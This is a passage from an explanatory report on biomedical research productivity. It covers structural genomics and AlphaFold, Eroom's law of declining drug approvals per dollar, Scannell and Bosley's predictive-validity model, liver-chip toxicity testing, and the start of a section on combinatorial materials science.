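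Ordinary laboratories determined most protein structures. Michalska and Joachimiak credit structural genomics with over 14,000 worldwide, about 8% of 170,000. Its share was much larger for protein families that had no known structure. Chandonia and Brenner (2023), in *Structural Genomics' Role in Innovative Structure Characterization*, report that between 2003 and 2007 the centers' output peaked at about 25 first structures of a family per month, as many as all other laboratories together. *Trends in structural coverage of the protein universe* (2014) attributes about half of the new coverage of known proteins to structural genomics, which produced only about 10% of new structures. But ordinary laboratories had provided most of the coverage before the programs matured. By early 2005, the centers had supplied the first structure for about 294 of the 2,736 Pfam families that had one.

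Standley and colleagues, some of whom worked on the Japanese effort, argue that AlphaFold shows the critics judged too hastily. They have a point, since structural genomics aimed to make good models of nearly all proteins possible, but its own method, homology modeling, could not produce them. The structures gained much of their value a decade or more later, when deep learning provided a better way to learn from them. But these counts don't show how much worse AlphaFold would be without the 8%. Petsko's alternative would also have added structures to the archive, though probably fewer from new families.

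Since the programs ended, the number of protein families that get a first structure has fallen to about 20 a month, which Chandonia and Brenner call a two-decade low. AlphaFold does not seem to have reversed this. Mohnen and Gans compared proteins that it predicts well with those it predicts poorly, before and after its release. For a fully covered protein, follow-up structures rose by 64%, but first structures did not increase and shifted toward close relatives of proteins already solved. Later AI systems may therefore have more data to learn from but less variety in it.

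### Predicted structures in drug discovery

By 2026 predicted structures had changed the early stages of drug discovery more than the later ones. A team with a new target can usually look up a model in seconds and can often use it to solve the phase problem in its own crystallography. Researchers sometimes rely on a confident prediction when they have no experimental structure. Experimental structures of proteins bound to other molecules, including drugs, help chemists improve a lead. Mohnen and Gans also found a marked increase in these structures, so AlphaFold seems to have made such experiments easier instead of replacing them.

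AlphaFold2 predicts the main fold of a single chain, but it doesn't predict the protein's other shapes or how a drug binds to it. A chemist working on a target like Gleevec's could therefore still start from the wrong shape. AlphaFold3, released in 2024, also models proteins together with small molecules, but Mohnen and Gans note that experiments remain especially useful for studying alternative shapes and checking how molecules bind.

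It is too early to see whether AlphaFold2 has affected drug approvals, since its first database appeared only in July 2021 and drugs take more than a decade to develop. Earlier gains in structural biology are not an encouraging precedent. Scannell and Bosley estimated in 2016 that solving a structure took less than a thousandth of the labor it had 50 years before, and that structure databases had grown 300-fold in 25 years. Yet research costs per drug rose for most of that time. A structure can help chemists find a molecule that binds the target, but most projects that reach human trials already have such a molecule. Many then fail because acting on the target doesn't help patients enough.

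## The falling productivity of drug research since 1950

The research cost of each new drug was rising even as cheaper screening, sequencing and structures reached drug companies. Jack Scannell and three colleagues described this trend in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012) and named it Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law of steadily improving computer chips. Others had noticed the problem much earlier. Scannell's OECD essay *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* cites a 1980 article in *Nature* on what was slowing drug innovation.

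### A halving every nine years

The measure divides the number of new drugs the FDA approves in a year by the industry's research spending in billions of inflation-adjusted dollars. It counts new biologics and new molecular entities, whose active ingredient the FDA has not approved before, but not generic copies or new doses of old drugs. The spending figures come largely from surveys by PhRMA, the US industry's trade association, and include the cost of failed projects.

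If the ratio halves every nine years, then

drugs per $ billion in year t = (drugs per $ billion in 1950) × 2^(−(t − 1950)/9)

Halving every nine years amounts to 6.67 halvings in the 60 years to 2010, which gives the roughly hundredfold fall (2^6.67 is about 102). Some reviews, such as *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, report a fall of about 80-fold, which corresponds to a halving every nine and a half years.

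Productivity fell because spending rose. According to Scannell, approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year until around 2010. PhRMA (2022) reports that its members spent $3.2 billion on research in 1983 and $50.7 billion in 2010. Consumer prices rose about 2.2-fold over those 27 years, so real spending grew roughly sevenfold, close to the eightfold rise that three halvings of productivity would require.

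The trend in drug approvals per dollar hardly depends on whether approvals are divided by the same year's spending or an earlier year's, as long as spending grows steadily. Spending in one year mostly pays for drugs that the FDA will approve much later. But if spending grows 8% a year in real terms, using the spending of five years earlier raises every point on the curve by about 47% without changing the rate of decline. The 2012 paper tested several delays and found a similar decline each time.

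The table below sets some of the technologies from earlier sections beside the trend line. Actual values vary around it from year to year.

| Date | Technology | Drugs per dollar on the trend line (1950 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Solid-phase synthesis | 37 |
| 1977 | Sanger's method of DNA sequencing | 13 |
| About 1985 | Cloned human proteins as targets | 7 |
| About 1989 | High-throughput screening of thousands of compounds a week | 5 |
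| About 1992 | Combinatorial chemistry in industry | 4 |
| 2000 | Draft human genome; mass production of protein structures begins | 2 |
| 2008 | Machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once | 1.1 |

Productivity had already fallen about 20-fold by 1989, so high-throughput methods can't have caused most of the decline. They also didn't visibly stop it. The clearest rise, in the mid-1990s, happened because the FDA, newly funded by company fees, cleared a backlog of applications. The period before 2010 is a fair test of screening and cloned targets, but it ended too early to show much effect from sequencing the human genome.

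### Four causes

Scannell and his co-authors called their first cause the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new medicine has to compete with old ones, much as a songwriter would struggle if the Beatles' whole catalog were free and listeners never tired of it. Scannell explains that generic drugs often settle at about a tenth of the original price and now fill over 90% of US prescriptions, up from about a third in 1994. Companies had launched nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s, so a new one must improve on cheap drugs that work as well as they ever did. The developer of pritelivir, a herpes treatment listed in the FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026), had to look for patients who had not responded to other therapies, in this case adults with weakened immune systems.

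The second cause is the cautious regulator. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, the US Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendment in 1962, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Later scandals led to more requirements, which regulators seldom removed. Scannell told Lubroth that he might now rename this cause, because regulators probably reflect what society expects, and most people would not want researchers to treat patients as they did in 1950.

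Human trials have become more expensive. Regeneron co-founder George Yancopoulos says that a trial cost $10,000 per patient when the drug company started in 1988 and can now cost as much as $500,000, according to *AI Versus Eroom's Law* in The Century of Biology, an investor's newsletter. Regulation may be one reason, but trials have also become more complicated.

The third is the "throw money at it" tendency. Drug research earned excellent returns for decades, so companies got used to responding to problems by adding staff and money. PhRMA members spent 11.8% of their sales on research in 1983 and 17.4% in 2010. Cancer research is a more recent example. Scannell notes that about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials as of 2018, chosen with laboratory models that nearly everyone involved thought inadequate. He suspects that the high prices of cancer drugs have drawn too many companies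 to the same few targets, though he told Lubroth that he had not seen a proper analysis of this.

The last cause is the "basic research–brute force" bias, the tendency to overestimate how much molecular biology and mass screening improve the odds that a compound will work in people. Scannell contrasts early target-based research with the discovery of the H2 antagonists, drugs that reduce stomach acid. His co-author Brian Warrington worked on these drugs with the pharmacologist James Black in the early 1970s. As Scannell described it to Lubroth, they tested some compounds in live animals, which showed the effect on acid, how the drug moved through the body and its side effects all at once. Each round was slow and covered very few compounds, but it yielded a lot of information. Later teams often maximized binding to the target first and ended up with compounds whose other faults they couldn't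 fix, as GSK found with antibiotics.

Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed, but the spending data suggest that cheaper laboratory work could not have raised productivity much by itself. Only 18% of the 2021 spending that PhRMA members assigned to a stage went to work before human trials. If all of that work had been free, each dollar would have produced about 22% more drugs. A much larger gain would have had to come from sending better candidates into trials, since, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, failures account for roughly three-quarters of development costs.

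### The low-hanging fruit explanation

Another explanation is that researchers made the easiest discoveries first, so each new drug takes more work. Scannell objects that researchers could make a practically unlimited number of compounds and that many possible targets remain unused. According to The Century of Biology, Ben Liu, head of the drug developer Formation Bio, recalls pitching a promising compound to a large company and hearing that it already had more good drugs than it could afford to develop.

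The explanation can also become circular if the only evidence that a discovery was easy is that somebody made it early. Better tools should have made some harder discoveries easy. Obesity is a difficult case for the view that the large opportunities were gone. The Century of Biology argues that biotechnology investors neglected it because large companies showed little interest in buying obesity drugs, which suggests that the obstacle was at least partly commercial.

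Scannell nevertheless accepts that generics push research toward diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, which may be inherently hard to treat with drugs. He also argues that the best laboratory models became commercially redundant because they worked. Animal tests for infections and high blood pressure picked out drugs that worked well in people, those drugs became cheap generics, and companies moved on to diseases whose models predict poorly. In that sense, drug research has run out of diseases that are easy to model and still lack a good, cheap treatment.

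The disagreement affects how much better tools can help. If discoveries have become scarce, a better method of finding them should help. It would help much less against competition from a good generic, because a new drug that worked just as well might still not be worth developing.

### The trend since 2010

Scannell told Lubroth that drugs per dollar have been roughly flat since 2010, and his OECD essay describes a modest uptick, although The Century of Biology credits him with showing that Eroom's law has "steadily continued." *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), which analyzed the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials from 2012 to 2023, also found that efficiency had recently stabilized. But it found no sustained turnaround, particularly because so many drugs were still failing late in trials.

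PhRMA's figures allow a rough check. In 2020 dollars, its members spent an average of about $58 billion a year in 2009–2011 and $92 billion a year in 2019–2021. Approvals roughly doubled over that decade, from about 25 to about 50 a year, so the number of drugs approved per billion dollars rose by a quarter, from 0.43 to 0.54. Under Eroom's law, it would have fallen to 0.20, and the FDA would have approved fewer than 20 drugs a year.

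This check probably overstates the industry's productivity. The Century of Biology says that small companies now account for about two-thirds of submissions for Phase I trials, and much of their spending is missing from the survey. PhRMA's membership also changes: it expelled 22 members in 2017 under a new rule on minimum research spending, according to InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles advocacy groups. But for the old trend to have continued, spending outside the survey would have had to grow from nothing to more than $150 billion a year in a decade, which isn't plausible. Scannell's description of a flat or slightly rising trend fits the data much better.

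The delay between spending and approval matters more in this period because spending grew unevenly. It was nearly level from 2007 to 2012 and then doubled by 2021, before adjusting for inflation. With a ten-year delay, the approvals of about 2020 are matched to the low spending of around 2010, and the improvement over the previous decade is just over a third instead of a quarter. The higher spending that followed is matched to later approvals, which would have to reach about 80 a year around 2030 to keep the ratio of approvals to spending level.

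The FDA approved 55 new drugs in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 46 in 2025, according to BioCentury's *FDA approves seven NMEs in December* (2026). It had approved 46 more by October 9, 2026, a pace of about 60 a year. The 16 largest companies spent $159 billion on R&D in 2025, down from $165 billion, according to BioSpace's *Pharma R&D Spend Drops 3.6% as Pipeline Prioritizations Take Shape*.

Other recent indicators are less encouraging than the number of approvals. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* (2026) reports that the number of drugs in development rose fourfold, from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, while approvals only about doubled. The number in development then fell 3.9% by the start of 2026, partly because the company that compiles the count changed its methods. About 90% of drugs that enter human trials still fail. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D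 Trends 2026* (2026) found that clinical development took longer in 2025, reversing the improvements of recent years, and that the gaps between trials grew by three months.

### Financial returns

Investors' returns have often moved separately from research productivity, though commentators sometimes cite them as evidence of it. Scannell told Lubroth that drug research earned high and fairly stable returns from the 1960s to about 2000, even as the number of drugs per dollar collapsed. Growing profits made up for the rising cost per drug. After 2000 they no longer did, and returns fell.

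Every year, the consulting firm Deloitte estimates the internal rate of return on large drug companies' late-stage projects. This is roughly the interest rate the companies would earn on their research if sales forecasts came true. The figures below come mainly from Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*.

| Year | Projected return |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 10.1% |
| 2019 | 1.5% |
| 2021 | 6.8% |
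| 2022 | 1.2% |
| 2023 | 4.3% |
| 2024 | 5.9% |
| 2025 | 7.0% |

Returns fell steeply in the 2010s, although the number of drugs per dollar had stopped falling by then. Estimated returns swung in 2021 and 2022 because COVID-19 products raised the estimate while they were in late development, then dropped out of it once regulators approved them.

The latest recovery depends on GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite and blood sugar. Deloitte calculates in *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* that without them the 2025 return would be 2.9%, down from 3.8% a year earlier. Obesity drugs make up about a quarter of the forecast sales of late-stage projects, up from 1% in 2022. A few very profitable drugs have raised the average return without making research as a whole more productive.

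Deloitte also puts the average cost of bringing a drug from discovery to launch at $2.67 billion in 2025, up from $2.23 billion in 2024 and $1.19 billion in 2010. Consumer prices rose by nearly half between 2010 and 2025, so the real increase was about 50%. This does not necessarily contradict a flat trend, because Deloitte covers only 20 large companies (12 when the series began), which now get 61% of their late-stage projects from outside. Deloitte's estimates reflect what these companies pay for licenses and acquisitions, so they can rise when small companies negotiate higher prices. Colin Terry, a Deloitte partner, says that AI has not yet reduced research costs across the industry and is probably adding to the cost of each drug.

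### What drugs per dollar leaves out

Approvals differ greatly in value. The FDA's list for 2026 has one entry for orforglipron, a pill for obesity, and one for a treatment for Menkes disease, a rare inherited disorder. Three of the 46 entries are imaging agents, not treatments. Another is an eye-disease version of bevacizumab, which doctors have used to treat cancer since 2004. The annual count also omits vaccines and gene therapies, which a separate part of the agency reviews (DCAT Value Chain Insights, *Small-Molecule Drugs & Product Innovation*, 2025). It therefore excludes the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which benefited billions of people.

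The recent improvement is harder to interpret because many new drugs treat rare diseases. Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*, reports that 25 of that year's approvals had orphan designation, a US legal status for such drugs. Scannell cites a 2020 analysis by Ringel and colleagues, which found that the number of eligible patients per new drug fell as approvals rose. If approvals double and each drug suits half as many patients, the number of people who could benefit stays the same. The extra drugs still have value, since a first treatment for a fatal disease may help each patient far more than another blood pressure pill. Years of healthy life gained would be a better measure, but nobody can calculate it precisely for every drug.

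The ratio also excludes the cost of capital, the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. At 10% a year, a dollar spent 12 years before approval costs $3.14 by approval. Adding two idle years to every project would raise investors' costs by 21% but hardly change the number of drugs per dollar. The ratio may therefore understate the damage from longer trials.

Estimates that do include the cost of capital vary widely for other reasons. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* compares two of them. Wouters and colleagues used public data on 63 drugs, mostly from small and medium-sized companies, and found a median cost of $985 million. DiMasi and colleagues used confidential data on 106 products from ten large companies and found an average of about $2.8 billion. Large companies may run more expensive trials, and DiMasi and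 colleagues also assumed lower success rates.

Changes in the records over sixty years also make the decline harder to measure. An approval from 1955, before companies had to prove that a drug worked, is not equivalent to one from 2010. Mergers and changes of membership affect PhRMA's spending series, which also includes trials that companies run after approval (13% of the 2021 total). General inflation may also be the wrong adjustment for spending. If scientists' pay and other research costs rose 1.5 percentage points a year faster than consumer prices, the same inflation-adjusted spending bought less research over time, and the fall in drugs per unit of actual research would be about 40-fold instead of a hundredfold. These corrections could shrink the decline considerably but probably could not eliminate it.

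### Whether the new tools slowed the fall

Productivity might have fallen even further without the new technologies. Competition from generics and the rising cost of trials would have made each drug more expensive to develop regardless of laboratory methods, and nobody can observe how the industry would have done with the tools of 1950. Scannell believes that laboratories became much more efficient but that worsening disease models offset the gains.

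The strongest case is for gene cloning, which made most biologics possible. These large molecules make up 55% of late-stage projects in Deloitte's 2025 analysis. If half of all new drugs would not exist without cloning, and the money spent on them would have produced no other drugs, then cloning doubled productivity and offset nine years of decline. The effect is probably smaller, since companies would have spent some of that money on other drugs.

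The same reasoning gives a smaller effect for high-throughput screening, which has supplied about a quarter to a third of new small-molecule drugs and candidates. Even if companies would have found none of these without screening, it raised the output of small-molecule drugs by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.5, enough to offset four or five years of Eroom's law. Genetic evidence, which so far supports few drug programs, may have raised the overall success rate by about 8%, enough to offset one year.

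## Why more tests did not produce more drugs

Drug research is a series of choices among candidates, so cheaper tests help only to the extent that they pick out the right ones. Scannell and Bosley modeled this idea mathematically and offered it as an explanation of Eroom's law. In their model, a small loss of predictive validity can cancel a tenfold or even hundredfold gain in throughput.

### The decision model

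Each candidate drug has a test score, Y, and a true merit, R, which is how well it would do in patients. Both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them, ρ (rho), is the test's predictive validity. When ρ is 1, the test ranks all candidates correctly, and when ρ is 0, its ranking is random.

The company pursues candidates that score at least yₜ. A candidate is good enough to become a drug if its merit is at least rₜ. These two thresholds sort the candidates into four groups:

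| | Merit of rₜ or more | Merit below rₜ |
|---|---|---|
| Score of yₜ or more | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Score below yₜ | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

The true positive rate, false positive rate and positive predictive value all follow from the sizes of these groups.

Raising yₜ, the score a candidate must exceed to be selected, requires testing more candidates, because about one in 100 scores above 2.33 but only one in 1,000 scores above 3.09. Raising rₜ, the threshold for counting as a good candidate, makes good candidates rarer. This happens when the existing drugs that a new drug has to beat become better and cheaper.

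The effects of successive stages multiply. Three stages that each pass 60% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones improve the ratio of good to bad 27-fold (3 × 3 × 3). If the first stage instead passes 20% of good and bad candidates alike, the improvement drops to ninefold, even if the compounds it selects do well in the second test.

### A larger screen or a better test

In this model, a candidate with a score of y has an expected merit of ρ × y. If a company tests N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, then

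expected merit of the top scorer = ρ × (expected maximum of N standard normal draws)

The expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution has no exact formula, but simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* put it at 3.85 standard deviations above the mean for 10,000 draws. For a million draws it is 4.86. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a close approximation, (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴, which grows very slowly because of the double logarithm. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 adds 1.34 standard deviations to the expected top score, and going from 10,000 to a million adds only 1.01.

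If a test has a predictive validity of 0.4, the best of 10,000 candidates has an expected merit of 0.4 × 3.85, or 1.54, and the best of a million has 1.94. If a company instead raises the test's validity to 0.5 and still screens 10,000 candidates, the best has an expected merit of 1.93. Raising the validity by 0.1 therefore helps almost as much as screening a hundred times as many candidates. To match a screen of 10,000 with a validity of 0.6, the company would have to screen about 150 million candidates with the original test.

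A candidate can be better than average and still not be good enough to become a drug. The last two columns of the table below therefore give the chance that the top scorer's merit is in the top thousandth of all candidates. For a candidate picked at random, that chance is 0.1%.

| Predictive validity | Expected merit, best of 10,000 | Expected merit, best of a million | Chance of success, best of 10,000 | Chance of success, best of a million |
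|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 0.4 | 1.54 | 1.94 | 5% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.93 | 2.43 | 9% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 3.08 | 3.89 | 49% | 90% |

The larger screen is nearly useless at a validity of 0.1 and very valuable at 0.8. Scannell and Bosley conclude that a company should improve a poor test before paying to run it faster.

*Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar calculation. With one good candidate in 1,000 and a throughput of 10,000, raising validity from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the positive predictive value from 5% to 10%. Increasing throughput 40-fold has about the same effect. The better test's advantage is somewhat smaller on this measure than on expected merit. This is because merit varies more among the high scorers on a weak test, so more of them are good enough by luck.

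Even an excellent test rarely identifies the single best candidate. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, in a group of about 190 candidates, test scores must have a correlation of 0.92 with true quality for the top scorer to have an even chance of being the best. A company can usually accept this because it needs a good drug, not the best possible one.

### Several tests in a row

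Scannell and Bosley also modeled several tests in a row. A tenth of the original candidates could pass each test, and the top tenth in merit counted as good. Finding one good candidate with a perfect test would therefore mean screening ten. All the tests were equally correlated with merit and with one another.

| Number of tests | Correlation | Candidates screened per true positive |
|---|---|---|
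| 1 | 0.9 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 33 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 70 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 22 |
| 4 | 0.3 | about 739 |

Weak tests raise the number of candidates a company must screen for each success because they reject many of the good ones. They also let more bad ones through. After four tests at 0.9, 91% of the surviving candidates are good, compared with only 48% after four tests at 0.3, even though the company has screened 34 times as many per success.

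A second test helps most if it correlates with merit but makes different mistakes from the first. If it correlates strongly with the first test but only weakly with merit, adding it can lower the positive predictive value. Agreement between two laboratory tests therefore doesn't mean that either is valid.

Scannell told Lubroth that he looks for "uncorrelated wrongness," meaning evidence from several imperfect models that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. He co-founded the drug company Etheros partly because its compounds had protected nerve cells in 12 blinded studies. The studies covered macaques, pigs, rats and mice, and conditions as different as spinal damage and normal aging. Etheros is still at an early stage, so there isn't yet enough evidence from its drugs to confirm his reasoning.

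### Disease models that use themselves up

If small differences in validity matter this much, a gradual decline in validity could explain why decades of cheaper tests did so little to produce more drugs. Scannell and Bosley argue that validity declines because good disease models, the animals and cell cultures that stand in for patients, lead to good drugs and then fall out of use. Oxford University's *Better engine, worse compass* gives the example of testing stomach acid drugs in dogs, which predicted the effect in people well. Researchers keep using poor models because those models don't produce cures and nothing better is available.

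From 1955 the US National Cancer Institute screened compounds for cancer drugs on two lines of mouse leukemia cells, and in 1985 it switched to 60 human cancer cell lines. Most cells in such lines grow fast, but Scannell and colleagues point out that while some blood cancers double in size every one to four days, some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. The screens led to drugs that cured childhood leukemias and a few other rare cancers but did little for most patients with advanced disease. Researchers had known since the 1960s that a cancer's growth rate affected its response to these drugs. Most cancers lay outside the models' domain of validity, the range of conditions in which a model predicts well.

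The way researchers use an animal also affects validity. By 2007 they had tried at least 883 stroke drugs in animals and 97 in people, but only aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug tPA clearly worked. In animal studies of tirilazad, one of the drugs that failed, treatment typically began 10 minutes after the stroke, compared with five hours in the human trials.

Companies may also have chosen less valid tests because they were faster. In the early 1930s Gerhard Domagk tested probably no more than several hundred dyes and found one that led to the first sulfa drug. The dye protected infected mice but did nothing to bacteria in a dish, because the body has to convert it into its active form. GSK ran 67 screens on isolated bacterial proteins, with up to 500,000 compounds in each, and none produced a drug. Scannell and colleagues calculate that the best of 200 compounds on a test with a validity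 of 0.8 is more likely to work than the best of ten million on a test with a validity of 0.2.

These two values are illustrative, since nobody measured the validity of either approach. GSK also wanted a drug that worked against many kinds of bacteria, which is harder to find than one like Domagk's. Scannell and colleagues reply that companies found many such drugs between the 1940s and the 1960s using tests similar to his.

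Hepatitis C provides better evidence because a new model came before the new drugs. Researchers isolated the virus in 1989 but couldn't grow it reliably in cells. Ten years later, Lohmann and colleagues created replicons, shortened viral genomes that copy themselves inside cells. A replicon lacks the genes for the virus's structural proteins, so it is less realistic than the whole virus, but it gives a strong and repeatable signal. Companies could then run large screens, which were useful because the replicon was a valid test. One such screen led to daclatasvir, and companies relied on replicons to develop every drug in the first wave of direct-acting hepatitis C treatments.

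### Why companies underinvest in better models

Scannell and colleagues estimate that raising the overall validity of research before human trials from 0.5 to 0.6 would be worth nearly as much to a large drug company as doubling the profit on each drug it launches. Scannell has a commercial interest in this conclusion because his consultancy advises firms that sell disease models. But if the estimate is even roughly right, companies should be spending heavily on better models, and he thinks most are not.

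Companies have less reason to pay for better disease models because competitors can copy the results. Scannell told Lubroth that some cancer researchers admitted their models were poor. But if their company paid for a better model and used it to find a good target, rivals would learn the target from the first published trial data and could make their own drugs against it. A patent protects a new compound much better than it protects the knowledge of which compounds to choose. Gilead's hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir was profitable enough to cause a political controversy, but Scannell and colleagues remark that few politicians have heard of replicons, the cell-based models of the virus used to develop such drugs.

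Scannell and colleagues also point out that in March 2022 the ten largest contract research organizations, which run tests and trials for drug companies, were worth about 7.5% as much on the stock market as the ten largest drug companies. This is weak evidence, because much of what these organizations sell is routine work unrelated to inventing better models.

Academic scientists have little reason to check whether a mouse responds to known drugs in the same way as patients, because the work is slow and seldom leads to a prominent paper. Company researchers who admit that their model is poor may lose their project. Scannell and colleagues cite a review of the documents that companies gave to clinical investigators for 28 compounds entering Phase I. Fewer than a third of the documents tried to justify the choice of animal model.

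Standard financial methods also hide the value of better decisions. They multiply the historical pass rates of successive stages, as if success at one stage had no bearing on success at the next. Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, consider two companies with the same costs and pass rates, one of which has become unusually good at choosing candidates. Their method separates the quality of the candidates from the quality of the decision:

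pass rate = (share good × true positive rate) + (share bad × false positive rate)

Suppose 20% of the candidates at both companies are good. The first company's test passes 60% of the good candidates and 40% of the bad ones, while the second's passes 90% of the good and 32.5% of the bad. Both tests pass 44% of all candidates. But 41% of the candidates that pass the second company's test are good, compared with 27% at the first, and a valuation based on historical pass rates would not reflect this difference.

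### How well the argument holds up

Researchers have rarely measured the correlations the argument depends on. Companies give only high-scoring candidates to patients, so they never learn how many good ones they rejected. This selection also distorts any correlation they calculate from the candidates they kept. If a company uses a test with a true correlation of 0.5 to select the top 1% of candidates, the correlation among those candidates is only about 0.18. Even without this problem, reliably distinguishing a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 would take hundreds of candidates.

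The normal distribution is an assumption too. Scannell and Bosley usually, but not always, got similar results when they repeated their analysis with other distributions. The choice of distribution matters most at the extremes, where large screens find their candidates. A larger screen helps more than the example above suggests if a few compounds are far better than a normal distribution predicts and also score far higher. It helps less if the highest scores come mostly from compounds that interfere with the assay.

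The comparison between validity and throughput also leaves out how hard each improvement is to make. Engineers know how to build a faster screening robot, but virologists spent a decade looking for a usable model of hepatitis C. Raising throughput a hundredfold may sometimes be easier than raising a correlation by 0.1. The comparison shows that better tests would be very valuable, but not that companies could have bought them with the money they spent on screening.

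The claim that predictive validity has declined since 1950 is the most speculative part of the argument. Nobody has a record of its average over that period, so Scannell and Bosley infer the decline largely from the fall in productivity that it is supposed to explain. In Oxford University's account, Scannell cautions that researchers can't yet say how much of the problem comes from using up good models and how much from choosing poor ones. He also gives an illustration in which each loss of 0.1 in correlation multiplies the number of compounds needed by ten, but this isn't a general result of the model. In the four-test example above, going from 0.9 to 0.3 raises the number 34-fold, whereas his illustration would imply a millionfold increase.

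Some later evidence fits the theory. Drugs whose targets have support from human genetics succeed more often, as they should if genetic evidence is a more valid guide than most laboratory models. Scannell and Bosley attribute the rise in approvals from about 2012 to better models of rare diseases and cancer subtypes with simple genetic causes. However, companies also had commercial reasons to move into those areas, so the rise is not conclusive evidence for the theory.

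### A direct measurement on liver chips

Researchers can measure validity more directly for toxicity, because some drugs passed animal tests and then damaged patients' livers. They can check whether a new test would have caught those drugs. Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues (2022), in *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*, did this with chips from the company Emulate. Each chip has two tiny channels separated by a porous membrane. Human liver cells grow in one channel and supporting cells from the liver in the other, while liquid flows past them.

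The team tested 27 drugs on 870 chips, and the people who dosed and scored the chips didn't know which drug was which. For each drug, the team compared the lowest concentration that harmed the cells with the peak concentration in patients' blood. The chips detected 12 of the 15 harmful drugs tested on cells from two donors (80%). Spheroids, small balls of liver cells that drug companies already use, had detected 8 of 19 (42%). After the team adjusted for the share of each drug that binds to proteins and so has no effect, the figures were 87% and 47%. The chips flagged no harmless drugs.

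Ewart and colleagues also calculated the rank correlation between the chip results and the severity of liver damage in patients. It was 0.78 with the adjustment for protein binding and 0.43 with the original method. The difference came from analyzing the same experiment in two ways, but in Scannell and Bosley's model a difference that large would far outweigh a hundredfold gain in throughput.

The results are promising but less certain than they look. The team chose the cutoff for the adjusted analysis using the same drugs it tested the chips on, so that the chips would catch as many harmful ones as possible without a false alarm. The 95% confidence interval for the 87% figure runs from 61.5% to 96%. The team tested only three harmless drugs on chips from both donors, and a test that wrongly flags 30% of harmless drugs would have about a one-in-three chance of clearing all three. The comparison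 with spheroids also favored the chips, because the team had added eight drugs that spheroids were known to predict poorly. Many of the team worked for Emulate, and Scannell was a co-author.

Ewart and colleagues estimate that using the chips in all small-molecule programs would be worth about $3 billion a year to the industry. This would raise the value of a typical set of projects by only 2.8%, because liver damage causes just 13% of safety-related trial failures. A better test of whether drugs work could be worth much more. But to check such a test, researchers need drugs that are known to work, and the diseases most in need of new treatments have few of them.

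## Combinatorial materials science and the Materials Genome Initiative

Materials research shows what parallel experimentation can do when the tests are more valid. A drug screen on a purified protein is a proxy for the drug's effect on patients, but a researcher looking for a superconductor can cool a sample and measure whether its electrical resistance disappears. If weak tests were the only obstacle in drug discovery, then cheaper experiments in materials research should have multiplied the number of new materials in use.

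### Thousands of materials on one chip

In combinatorial materials science, researchers make many compositions side by side, often as tiny squares of thin film on one chip. The physicist Xiao-Dong Xiang, the chemist Peter Schultz and their colleagues introduced the modern technique in *A combinatorial approach to materials discovery* (1995). They tried it on copper-oxide superconductors, ceramics that carry current without resistance at relatively high temperatures.

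According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, its researchers' first materials library was a chip with 16 squares. They coated every square with copper, then added oxides of bismuth, calcium, lead and strontium one at a time, each through a mask that exposed a different half of the squares. Each square therefore held a different one of the 16 (2⁴) possible combinations of the four oxides. The layers were 1 to 10 nanometres thick, thin enough that heating the chip mixed them into compounds.

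Each additional mask of this kind doubles the number of combinations. A later scheme uses masks that leave a quarter of the chip open. The researcher rotates each mask through four positions and deposits a different ingredient at each position, so every square gets one of the four. Five masks and 20 depositions produce 4⁵, or 1,024, compositions. Split-and-mix chemistry multiplies compounds in much the same way, but on the chip, a square's position identifies its contents.

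The Berkeley team then made libraries of 128 squares from seven metals and found superconducting films in two families of copper oxides. Researchers already knew both families, so the experiment showed that the method worked but did not find a new superconductor. The films still worked in squares 0.2 millimetres wide, small enough to fit 10,000 on a square inch. Schultz said this would let researchers test new materials 10,000 times as fast as the usual rate of about one a day.

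That forecast assumed measurement would keep up. Koinuma and Takeuchi (2004), in *Combinatorial solid-state chemistry of inorganic materials*, trace the idea to the 1960s, when researchers evaporated several metals at once so that the composition varied across a wafer. It didn't catch on then, largely because they lacked computers and fast ways to measure the samples. If each measurement takes ten minutes, one instrument needs 69 days to measure a chip with 10,000 squares.

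Some properties are easy to screen. A researcher can put a library of light-emitting materials under an ultraviolet lamp and see at once which squares glow. Thermal conductivity and stiffness are much harder to measure on a speck of thin film. Koinuma and Takeuchi add that two devices made from the same class of material may need different tests, so researchers often had to invent an instrument for each new application.

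### Symyx

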